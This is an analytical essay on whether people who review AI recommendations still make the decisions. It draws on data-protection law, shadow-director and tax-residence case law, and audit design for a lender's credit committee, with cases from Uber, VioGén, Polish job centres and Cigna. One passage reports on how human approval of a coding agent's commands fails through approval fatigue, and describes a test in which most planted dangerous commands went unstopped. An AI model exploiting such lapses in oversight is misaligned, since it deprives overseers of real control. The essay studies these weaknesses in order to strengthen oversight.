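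The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him personally before closing the account. The court thought this made it plausible that a human had really intervened. An interview is useful evidence because it can give the reviewers information that the software lacked and a reason to change their minds. But a company can hold interviews for show. The court's finding would be more convincing if Uber had produced cases in which a driver's answers led the team to overrule the software.

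Uber's written process was better than most, since it required two people to agree and to look beyond the software. Uber lost because it could not show what those people had contributed to the decisions about these three drivers. The Amsterdam court held that doubt against the company, whereas in Smithton, the English shadow director case, the defendant got the benefit of the doubt when his role was unclear. The Amsterdam approach is fairer when the company controls the records and the person affected has never seen them.

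Uber's later, much larger fine adds little on this question. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber had automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and the authority found that it had also closed some permanently when low ratings persisted. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports Uber's reply that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed.

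CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, bases the finding on the "complete absence of human intervention". If nobody reviewed the suspensions, the authority did not need to decide what makes a review genuine. The collective claim described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* does not raise that question either, because it alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human involvement.

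### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if "no meaningful human involvement" went into it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or finances. Ministers can make regulations specifying when involvement is or is not meaningful, so a future government could declare a particular kind of review sufficient.

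Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. EU law prohibits solely automated decisions with some exceptions, but the provisions generally allow them in the UK with safeguards, and keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender whose staff rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations can therefore often continue, but it must tell applicants about the decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Human intervention does little to protect applicants if the second person also rubber-stamps the AI's recommendation.

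The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence the decision". Decisions would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could reject every recommendation but had never read one. This test measures what economists call formal authority, while the general test comes closer to measuring real authority.

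More detail is available in the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which dates from 31 March. The draft expects the human to:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
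- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should review every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the person took part. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in its decisions.

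One of the draft's examples shows how hard the standard is to apply. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. It probably is, if the manager sometimes decides that a warning would be unfair. It would be much more doubtful if the manager had issued a warning after every flag for three years, which the example doesn't address.

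ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* has a similar gap. It contrasts a reviewer who can exercise real influence and has the competence and authority to change the decision with one who applies the system's output without meaningful consideration. A capable manager who has stopped thinking about the recommendations fits both descriptions. The draft guidance handles this better because it requires the reviewer to assess each decision as well as have the power to change it.

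The guidance was still unfinished in mid-November 2026, when the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The Commission had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the regulator settles the new one, which will also inform a statutory code on AI. The Act's definition is binding, but the list of criteria could change.

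### Thresholds in California and New York City

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

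The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A covered business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it was used, and in many cases let them opt out. According to Rijo, the state approved the regulations in September 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 businesses are still preparing to comply.

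An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision by supplying a key factor in it, but the agency removed this wording before it adopted the rules. Under the final text, an advisory system falls outside the rules if a well-trained reviewer analyses every file and has the power to refuse, however often the system's advice settles the outcome. The removed wording would have brought the rules closer to the SCHUFA ruling.

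New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must commission an independent bias audit of a covered tool, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool if its output, such as a score or a ranking, substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision making. The city's rules define that phrase in three ways:

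1. the employer relies only on the output;
2. the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
3. the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

This definition depends on the weight of the advice, not on the reviewer's competence or effort. A score that makes up only 30 per cent of an assessment is covered if every other criterion counts for less. A tool that supplies one of two equally weighted criteria is not covered on that ground. The approach works reasonably well when the employer combines the criteria by a formula, but badly when a recruiter reads a recommendation alongside an application, because the recruiter may not know how much weight they gave it. An employer can write that the score is only one factor among many while its recruiters invite the ten highest-scoring candidates.

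### Acting under dictation

English public law has long required officials to make their own decisions. If Parliament gives a discretion to one minister, that minister cannot simply carry out the wishes of another. The usual example is H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government (1970). Lavender wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland, and appealed to the Minister of Housing for planning permission. The minister refused because the Minister of Agriculture opposed releasing the land. His letter explained that his policy was to release such land only if the Minister of Agriculture did not object.

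Mr Justice Willis quashed the refusal. The Minister of Housing was allowed to have a policy, consult the Minister of Agriculture and give the agricultural objection a lot of weight. But he had made the objection conclusive, so the Minister of Agriculture had in effect decided an appeal that Parliament had entrusted to the Minister of Housing.

The court needed only one decision, not the history of obedience that Deverell would require, and the best evidence was the minister's own explanation of that decision. The case therefore suggests that, before counting any decisions, an investigator should look for a standing rule that gives the adviser a veto. The directors who reportedly agreed not to invest without VITAL's corroboration had adopted much the same rule as the Minister of Housing, with an algorithm in place of the Minister of Agriculture. A lender adopts such a rule if its manual forbids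 staff to approve a loan when the AI objects. The staff may read every file and often disagree with the AI, but it still settles every case in which it recommends refusal.

Few decision makers are as candid as the Minister of Housing was in Lavender. A decision maker who knew about that case would write that he had given the objection "great weight" and reach the same result. The court would then have to look behind the stated reasons, as judges do in the shadow director cases.

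### Whether a board decided or only signed

UK tax law generally treats a foreign company as resident in the UK if its central management and control is there. Some taxpayers have therefore appointed boards abroad to approve transactions that advisers in the UK designed. When the tax authority challenges such an arrangement, the court has to determine whether the foreign board made the decisions.

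Wood v Holden (2006) concerned a couple who were selling their business and wanted to avoid capital gains tax. Their accountants, Price Waterhouse, devised a plan in which a Dutch company bought shares and sold them on. The company's managing director, a Dutch trust company owned by the bank ABN AMRO, signed the documents put in front of it. The tax tribunal decided that the company was resident in the UK, partly because its director had given so little thought to the transactions. The High Court reversed this decision, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal.

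Lord Justice Chadwick distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates. Price Waterhouse had a lot of influence, but the Dutch director could have refused to sign and chose not to. Poor information does not stop a choice from counting as a decision. In the High Court, Mr Justice Park had accepted that the result might be different if directors signed mindlessly, without even considering what the documents were. This standard is low enough that a reviewer who spent two minutes on an AI's recommendation and found it reasonable could probably meet it.

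A board can take care over a decision and still be found not to have made it, as happened in HMRC v Development Securities (No 9) Ltd (2020). A British property group's three Jersey subsidiaries bought assets from the group for more than they were worth, as part of a plan to create tax losses. The deal made no commercial sense for the subsidiaries, but their Jersey directors checked carefully that it was lawful and then approved it. The First-tier Tribunal found that the directors had acted on the parent company's instructions without considering the merits, so the subsidiaries were resident in the UK. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision, and the Court of Appeal restored it.

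The Jersey directors resemble many people who review an AI's recommendations. A loan officer may confirm that the file is complete, the applicant is eligible and the recommendation is within the lender's policy. These checks take time, leave good records and can stop unlawful loans. But an officer who never considers whether the applicant should get the loan has left that question to the AI, just as the Jersey directors left the merits to their parent company.

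### Where the tests disagree

The table compares these tests with the test for shadow directors after Deverell. Under that test, someone whose advice a board habitually follows can be a shadow director even if the board considered the advice and agreed with it.

| Test | What counts as a human decision | Main evidence | Where it can differ from the shadow director test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, as applied to Uber | A person had an actual influence on this decision | What the reviewers did, and any contact with the person affected | One decision is enough, and the organisation has to explain the reviewers' part |
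| SCHUFA | The recipient does not draw strongly on the score | What happens to people with poor scores | The reviewer's care may be irrelevant |
| UK Act and draft guidance | Meaningful involvement before the decision applies | Training, authority and a record of each assessment | Habitual but properly considered agreement can pass |
| California | The reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the result | The reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority | Strong influence does not matter if the review is adequate |
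| New York City | The output is not the only or weightiest criterion, and does not overrule other conclusions | The weight of each criterion | A tool can be covered even if people often depart from it |
| Acting under dictation | The official exercises the discretion personally | Stated reasons and standing policies | One dictated decision is enough |
| Company residence | The board considers whether to act, even on poor information | Minutes, correspondence and what the directors considered | A board that accepts advice after thinking about it has made the decision |

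The disagreements are clearest for a loan officer who reads every file, thinks about it and nearly always follows the AI. Under California's rules and Wood v Holden, the officer would be the decision maker, and probably under the British guidance too if the records were good. Under SCHUFA, the AI's output could still be the decision if a poor rating nearly always led to a refusal. Under Deverell, the AI could also be the decision maker, at least if it were a person, because the officer habitually follows it, even after thinking about each file. These results can all be right because the tests serve different purposes. A tax court is deciding where a company is resident, whereas the court in SCHUFA had to ensure that somebody could explain a refusal to the applicant.

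Whether the officer has real authority depends on what the officer would have decided if the AI had recommended the opposite, and most of these tests do not require anyone to establish that. The Minister of Housing's letter came close to showing it, because his policy implied that he might have granted permission if the Minister of Agriculture had not objected. Uber's records contained nothing comparable for the three drivers who won. Even a complete record of the loan officer's diligent reading would not show whether the opposite recommendation would have changed the decision.

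## Setting the test and its scope before looking at the data

An organisation should write down which of these legal tests it will use, and the scope of the test, before it opens its records. The tests can give different results for the same loan officer, so an organisation that sees the records first can pick one that clears its staff. It can also influence the result by choosing which decisions, months and people to include.

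In an invented example, a lender's five-person credit committee votes on 1,000 loan applications a year, or about 20 a week. An AI reads each application and recommends approving or declining it. The members see the recommendation together with the applicant's file before they vote, and three votes decide the outcome. Under the lender's policy, the decision belongs to the committee alone. The AI version stays the same all year. The lender's internal auditor wants to know whether the committee still makes the decisions in practice.

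### The working test

The auditor can adapt the legal tests to AI advice as follows. The AI is the real decision maker if:

1. the organisation reserves a defined class of decisions to humans;
2. the evidence covers a defined period, long enough for a habit to form;
3. the AI gave advice on most decisions in the class during that period;
4. a governing majority of the humans followed the advice as a settled practice;
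5. many of the decisions would have differed had the advice differed;
6. the humans failed to depart from the advice when they had reason to.

The test and its scope come mostly from the shadow director cases. As in Deverell, influence over part of the business is enough, so the auditor can examine lending alone. The decisions must be ones that the lender reserves to humans, because if an organisation openly lets software decide, the decision maker isn't hidden.

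The need for a period comes from the word "accustomed", which Australian courts have read as "habitual compliance over a period of time", according to Hall & Wilcox's *Can a company be a shadow director of another company?*. LHAG, another law firm, similarly looks for a regular course of conduct in its guide *Shadow Director The Puppet Master* (2022). The requirement of a governing majority comes from Ultraframe and *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others*, and it can decide a case. In Smithton, according to Walker Morris (2014), there was no evidence that a majority of the board habitually followed Naggar's instructions.

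Requiring advice on most decisions is stricter than the law. In *Ho v Akai Pty Limited (in liquidation)* (2006), the Federal Court of Australia accepted that a shadow director's influence may be strategic, such as setting the conditions on which a company operates. Someone with that influence might seldom give advice. The stricter rule misses few such cases if the auditor defines the class of decisions narrowly enough. If an AI advised only on loans above £100,000, for example, the class should be those loans.

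The counterfactual requirement applies the point about causation in Buzzle by comparing the committee's decision with the one it would have made on different advice. HopgoodGanim's *Are you a shadow director?* explains that proving causation does not require proof that the directors used no discretion. A comparison with no advice could miss the committee's dependence on the AI. Suppose an applicant submits forged payslips, the AI recommends refusal, and the committee refuses. Without an AI, the members might have checked the payslips and refused anyway. But if the AI had recommended approval, they might have approved the application without checking.

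### When there is reason to depart from the advice

The final requirement is an addition to the case law. It is needed because Deverell covers people who consider advice before following it, as well as those who obey mechanically. Applied strictly, that rule would count against people who are right to follow a very accurate adviser.

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about scans correctly 85 per cent of the time, an AI does so 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability (0.95 × 0.15) + (0.05 × 0.85) = 0.185. In 2,000 scans, that makes 370 disagreements, of which the AI is right in 285 and the doctor in 85. If the doctor always backed her own view in these cases, she would make 285 mistakes instead of the 85 she would make by following the AI, so she should follow the AI when she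 knows nothing else about a scan.

The 85 scans still matter, but the doctor can get them right only if something sets them apart, such as a shadow caused by an old injury that the AI had no record of. If she ignores such evidence whenever the AI disagrees with her, her review doesn't protect patients. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes a similar condition for meaningful human control, called reason-responsiveness. The idea comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are morally responsible for an action only if the process that produced it recognises and responds to reasons, especially strong ones.

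To assess counterfactual influence, the auditor considers how the committee would decide on the same loan file if the advice were different. The complementary test, for reason-responsiveness, keeps the advice the same but uses a file with a strong reason against it. If the committee's decisions change with the advice but not with the file, the committee is adding very little.

For the lender, a reason to depart from the AI's recommendation is information that the committee had at the time and that counts against the recommendation under the lending policy, such as a payslip showing half the income the AI used. A later default is not enough to show that the committee had such a reason, because some sound loans fail. Outcomes also can't show which refusals were mistakes, because the lender never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

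This requirement narrows the finding, because people who sensibly defer still give up real authority. The auditor may find that the AI controls most outcomes but the committee overrules it when the file gives reason to. The auditor should report both facts, because the committee then has a working veto, even if it seldom needs it.

### Habitual compliance or surrender of judgment

The cases offer two standards for judging the committee. One, from Deverell, is habitual compliance. The other is older and requires that directors "surrender their discretion", as Vistra puts it. Buzzle is closer to the older standard. In the passage that Mondaq quotes, the test is met only if the board treats the other person's wishes as "a sufficient reason so to act", rather than as one factor in its own decision.

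The main advantage of testing for habitual compliance is that a board cannot defeat the test by keeping good minutes. A 2023 High Court judgment published by The National Archives provides an example. Gordon Verhoef was the main investor behind a group of companies with experienced, able directors and boards that kept proper minutes, some of which called him a "consultant". The directors did not always accept his views, and the judge agreed that they were not mere puppets, but said that this "is not the test". He held that Verhoef had been a de facto director, and would otherwise have held that he was a shadow director, because he had "a decisive influence".

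Investigators have another reason to use this standard for AI advice. Members of a committee with automation bias may sincerely believe that they weighed everything, so their accounts of their own thinking are unreliable. But habitual compliance does not distinguish dependence from well-founded agreement.

Surrender of judgment is the fairer standard when someone may be blamed, because it clears a member who reached the same view as the AI on her own. Australian law makes a similar distinction when it protects directors' business judgments. Bell explains that a director's belief can be rational if some arguable reasoning supports it, even if unconvincingly. But he doubts that a director who blindly adopts an AI's recommendation has made a judgment at all.

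It is hard to prove that a committee has surrendered its judgment to an AI, because this happens in people's heads. Requiring written reasons does not solve the problem, because the committee can have the AI write a paragraph for every file.

The choice should depend on what the lender will do with the result. To decide whether to treat the committee as a safeguard, the lender should start with habitual compliance, because even a conscientious member who always follows the AI may catch no errors. Before disciplining a member, it should require evidence that the member surrendered their judgment. The working test starts with habitual compliance and then looks for cases where members followed bad advice, which are the best outward sign of surrender.

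### Where an AI differs from a shadow director

An AI has no will or interest of its own that the law recognises, so the auditor lacks the evidence that courts get when an adviser and the directors want different things. A court can also ask whether someone who could control a board actually did so, as Bright Law reports of Buzzle. An AI produces a recommendation for every application whether or not anyone intends to obey it, so the auditor can learn about its power only from what the committee does.

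An AI's lack of a will weakens the analogy less than it seems to, because Deverell does not require proof of what the adviser intended. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that a machine's output can acquire authority through delegation and an organisation's rules, even if the machine does not understand its role as a human would. The lack of a will matters more after a finding, because shadow director law imposes duties on the person behind the board, and an AI cannot owe any.

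Scale is a more serious difficulty. Shadow director cases usually concern one company or group, whereas a provider may supply the same AI to thousands of lenders. A finding about one lender does not carry over to the others, because a more careful committee may overrule the same recommendation. But an investigator who examines each lender separately will miss the combined effect of their decisions. If every lender in a town follows the same AI, an applicant it wrongly recommends rejecting cannot borrow from any of them, although each lender has made only one mistake. Oman Observer's *How AI is reshaping corporate governance and D&O risk* calls this kind of exposure "aggregation risk", a term borrowed from insurers that cover many properties in one area. The provider, or a regulator with results from many lenders, is better placed to detect it.

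An update can replace an AI adviser overnight with a different one under the same name, which rarely happens with human advisers. The lender's committee would probably keep following the AI's recommendations after an update, because it would see the same screen. The auditor can therefore count compliance with both versions towards a single settled practice. But the habit might no longer be justified, since evidence that the old version was accurate may be a poor guide to the new one.

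*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes that an organisation act on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and the result of a process it has already validated. If it gives 80 per cent of the weight to an AI that proposes lending £50,000, and 20 per cent to a process that proposes £30,000, it lends £46,000. The AI's weight depends mainly on externally validated evidence, not on the AI's reported confidence, and changes as the evidence does.

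In Dixon's simulations, this approach did best on a combined governance score when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. A simpler rule that moved quickly towards the validated process did best when the AI was persistently poor. The simulations did not involve real committees. A committee that votes to approve or decline cannot average the two answers, but it can still apply the principle by checking more files after an update until it has as much reason to trust the new version as it had to trust the old one.

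### Whether AI advice is professional advice

The exception for professional advisers could be read as covering the AI. Credit risk is a specialist subject, and a committee that follows a well-tested specialist acts sensibly. Bell also cites scholars who argue that directors may sometimes need to consult AI to be adequately informed. It would be odd to encourage people to seek this advice and then treat their reliance on it as evidence that they have stopped deciding.

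The AI's lack of a professional's accountability is a better argument against the exception than the exception's wording. The *Companies Act 2006* protects a person who gives advice in a professional capacity, and software is not a person. But that wording is not decisive for an internal audit, which need not follow the statute.

Bell explains that, even when advisers are human, Australian law presumes a director's reliance on professional or expert advice is reasonable only if the director relied on it in good faith and independently assessed it. He asks how a director could make that assessment if nobody can know the data or reasoning behind an AI's advice.

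The lender should therefore not exempt the AI, but should give the committee credit for relying on it sensibly. The requirement about reasons to depart already does this. If the lender has tested the AI on similar applications, and the members depart from its advice when a file gives them reason to, their high rate of agreement does not count against them. If nobody has tested the AI, its provider's description of it as an expert should carry no weight.

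### Choosing what to count

Where loan officers decide alone, the lender should test each officer separately, because an average across ten officers could hide two who never disagree with the AI. A committee is harder to test, and the auditor should not assume that it follows the AI just because the lender's analysts do. In Buzzle, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight on the Shadows*, Apple's finance director dealt mainly with executives, and employees carried out Apple's recommendations on hiring a financial controller. The court did not treat this as evidence that the directors were accustomed to following Apple, because the board had not considered the appointment.

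Even a record of each member's votes can overstate how many members follow the AI. If four members follow the chair and the chair follows the AI, all five will appear to follow the AI, though only the chair pays attention to it. Ho v Akai allows for such chains. The court was deciding only whether there was an arguable case, but it thought the directors of an electronics distributor might have had a hierarchy of shadow directors, with a chief executive above the managers who gave the instructions.

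The same reasoning applies if a lender uses several models, such as one that estimates an applicant's income, another that looks for fraud and a third that combines their results. If the committee sees only the combined recommendation, the auditor can treat the three as one adviser and work out later which matters most. If the committee sees separate recommendations that sometimes conflict, the auditor should test the committee's response to each.

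Another choice is whether to count all applications or only contested ones. Most applications at most lenders are routine, and agreement on them reveals little. Suppose 800 of the lender's 1,000 applications are routine and 200 are difficult. A committee that followed the AI on every routine application but on only half of the difficult ones would agree with it on 90 per cent of all applications.

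The lender should use features of the file to define a contested application. Here, an application is contested if the lending policy leaves the result to judgment, for example because the applicant has a short credit history. The definition should not depend on whether the committee disagreed with the AI or argued among themselves, because if the members had stopped thinking, no applications would meet it. Routine applications should stay in the inquiry, because an attentive committee is most likely to catch a mistaken recommendation on an easy file.

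The lender must also decide which recommendation counts if the AI produces more than one. In Verhoef's case, the directors objected to his proposal for calculating management fees and he came to agree with them, so everybody supported the final position even though the directors had changed it. Similarly, if a committee member corrects an applicant's income and the AI then changes its recommendation, a record of only the final recommendation would show agreement and hide the member's contribution. The auditor should therefore use the first recommendation the committee saw.

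The table sets out the lender's choices. The percentages are matters of judgment, because the cases do not supply any.

| Part of the test | What the lender writes down |
|---|---|
| Class of decisions | All 1,000 applications, with separate results for the 800 routine and 200 difficult ones |
| Period | One calendar year, divided into quarters |
| Advice | The first recommendation that the committee saw on each application |
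| Settled practice | The same three or more members vote with the AI on at least 90 per cent of difficult applications in every quarter |
| Counterfactual influence | The opposite advice would have changed the committee's decision on at least half of the difficult applications |
| Failure to depart | The committee follows the AI in more than half of the cases where the file contains a reason to reject its recommendation |

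A lender could set lower percentages for loans where a mistake would do more harm, as long as it sets them before the auditor sees any votes.

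## Reading the records for agreement, overrides and time spent

Once the test is fixed, the lender's auditor can open the records. The credit committee's decision matched the AI's recommendation on 970 of the year's 1,000 applications. The agreement rate is 97 per cent, and the override rate, the share of decisions that depart from the recommendation, is 3 per cent. These figures are easy to calculate, but they don't prove that the AI is in charge, because two very different committees could have the same rates.

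### Two committees with the same agreement rate

On the first committee, the members read every file and form their own view, without any influence from the AI. The members and the AI each reach the right result on 98.5 per cent of applications, and the AI's mistakes are independent of theirs. Both are right on 0.985 × 0.985 = 97.02 per cent of applications and both are wrong on another 0.02 per cent, so they agree on about 970 applications in 1,000.

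The second committee reads only 100 of the 1,000 applications. It disagrees with the AI on 30 of those and follows the AI's advice on the other 900 applications without reading them. This committee also agrees with the AI on 970 applications, but the AI effectively decided 900 of them.

The 30 overrides do not show which committee is better, either. On the first committee, about half of them correct a mistake by the AI, and the other half replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. The calculation also assumes that the committee and the AI make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful when both work from the same file. Forged payslips, for example, may fool both, so that they agree more often than their accuracy would suggest.

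Separating routine from difficult applications helps a little.

| Applications | Number | Decision matched the AI | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Difficult | 200 | 186 | 93% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The committee and the AI would each have to be right about 96 per cent of the time to agree on 93 per cent of the difficult applications by independent judgment. That accuracy is hard to believe, especially if experienced lenders often disagree with each other about such files. The lender could check how often its committee members disagree by having each record an initial judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

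In every quarter, the same three members each voted with the AI on at least 46 of the 50 difficult applications. This passes the lender's 90 per cent mark for a settled practice, but three careful readers who happened to share the AI's view could pass it too.

A change over time would be more revealing. If the agreement rate had climbed from 95 per cent in the first quarter to 99 per cent in the last, an improvement in the AI could not explain the rise, because the lender used the same version all year. The applications might have become easier, or the members might have learned from the AI. But if the members were also spending less time on each file, the most likely explanation would be that they had stopped checking.

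### Decisions that the rate leaves out

An agreement rate depends on which decisions it includes, as the figures for coding agents show. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93 per cent of requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a figure of 97 per cent.

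According to the August post, users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they reject its requests to run commands. Part of the gap must come from the decisions themselves, since most commands are harmless and even a careful user would allow them, whereas a plan can be wrong in many ways. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. The approval rate cannot establish this, but when Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a test, paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of them.

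Neither approval rate includes commands that ran without a request for approval. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without one, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all requests. A lender's figures have the same gap if software rejects applicants before the committee sees them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced on 24 March that Claude could make permission decisions for the user while a separate safeguard monitored its actions. In August, Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Users now answer fewer permission requests, so approval rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

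### Overrides in only one direction

Agreement rates raise a different problem in VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, the software calculates a risk level, and that level determines how much protection the woman receives. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies algorithms, reports that officers keep the software's risk level in 95 per cent of cases. It concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

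That may be right, but the 95 per cent is weak support for it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces the figure to a 2014 study, which predates several versions of the form. Also, officers could raise the level but not lower it. An officer might think the level is too low in 5 cases out of 100 and too high in 10. She would raise the five but have to leave the ten alone, so the records would show 95 per cent agreement although she agreed with the software in only 85 cases.

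An officer who doubts a low rating could save a life by raising it. In Madrid in 2022, Lobna Hemid told police that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. As The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports, an officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband later killed her. One case cannot show how often officers defer, but it does show why an investigator counting overrides should separate agreement with low ratings from agreement with the highest rating, which nobody can raise.

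Spain has since rebuilt the system. A 2019 revision added a second calculation, for the risk of a lethal assault, that can raise the level automatically. This would tend to reduce overrides for a good reason, because the software now makes some of the corrections officers once had to make. VioGén-2 followed in October 2024 (Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). Its police protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect in summer 2025. It abolishes the lowest rating, under which the police recorded no appreciable risk, and still allows officers to change the result only upwards. The 95 per cent figure therefore comes from an earlier system, and we can infer little from it about how officers use the present one.

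The lender's committee can override the AI in both directions, but the auditor should still count the two kinds of override separately. If all 30 overrides turned a recommended approval into a refusal, the AI's recommendation was final whenever it recommended refusal.

### When disagreement takes more work

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, with access to different kinds of help. A counsellor interviewed the person and entered the answers, and the software proposed a profile, which the counsellor could change. According to early ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases, or about one in 170.

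In the same figures, 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but more than 99 per cent of the computer's profiles were left unchanged. A ministry could accurately have cited the first figure to reassure the public, and a critic could as accurately have replied with the second. The first figure does show that many counsellors knew how to change a profile, so ignorance of the option cannot explain why they so rarely used it.

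Overrides were rare partly because they took extra work. To change a proposed profile, the counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a reminder that it registered every change. Accepting the profile required no justification. With an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, even a short explanation was a burden. A low override rate under these conditions reflects the effort of disagreeing as well as confidence in the software, and nobody can tell from the rate alone how much each contributed.

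Asking for a justification discourages careless or biased overrides and gives the person affected something to challenge. But if the lender asks for one only when the committee departs from the AI, the auditor will have 30 explanations to read and none for the 970 decisions that most need explaining. It would be fairer to ask for the same short statement either way. If that is too much work for 1,000 applications, the lender can require it for all overrides and for a random sample of agreements, chosen after the vote so that nobody knows in advance which ones they will have to explain.

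The Polish override rate also leaves out counsellors' influence before the software produced a profile. They chose how to ask the questions and which fixed answers to tick. The form had no option for homelessness, for example, so one counsellor might tick "too much competition" and another "health restrictions". Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the profile for people furthest from work, regardless of the automatic scoring. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) likewise found that the computer was the definitive decision maker for many clerks, while others adjusted the profile to suit the person in front of them.

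A clerk who changes the answers until the software gives the profile they want has made the decision, even though the record shows perfect agreement. The same can happen at the lender if an analyst adjusts an applicant's income figure before the committee sees the first recommendation. The auditor therefore needs the history of both the data and the advice.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules on what data the job centres could use belonged in a statute, and Poland abandoned the profiling system the following year.

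### Time per decision

A time record can rule out careful reading, which an agreement rate cannot do. The lender's average file has 4,800 words, which a member reading 240 words a minute needs about 20 minutes to read. Each member handles 20 applications a week, so the reading should take 6 hours and 40 minutes. But the log records a median of 40 seconds for a member to accept the AI's recommendation. At that pace, the week's applications take a little over 13 minutes.

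In 40 seconds a member can read 160 words, or one thirtieth of the file. Experienced lenders can skip much of a file because it is standard wording, but even if only 600 words mattered, reading them would take two and a half minutes. The 160 words may well be the AI's own summary, in which case the member has checked the recommendation only against the AI's account of the file.

The auditor should first rule out some innocent explanations. Members may have read the files the evening before, on paper or in another program, and opened the voting screen only to record a decision. An analyst may have briefed them. The median may also be low because members sensibly save their time for difficult files. If 800 of 1,000 applications are routine, members could spend 20 minutes on every difficult one without changing the median much. At this lender, however, the median approval on difficult applications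 takes 70 seconds, enough time to read 280 words.

Time spent also helps to distinguish the two committees described earlier. If the log showed that members had spent ten minutes or more on only 100 files, and that all 30 overrides were among them, the second committee would be the better match. The members would have overridden the AI on 30 per cent of the files they read properly. At the same rate, if they had read the other 900 properly, they would have overridden it on 270 of them. That estimate is probably too high, because people tend to read the files that already look wrong. Someone would have to read a random sample of the 900 to find out how much too high it is.

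Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that Polish profiling interviews lasted an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. The researchers infer that counsellors may have skipped some questions. The short times cast doubt on the information entered into the software, as well as on the review of its output.

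The best-known figure of this kind comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* on PxDx, a system that compared treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures. Patients sued the company later in 2023.

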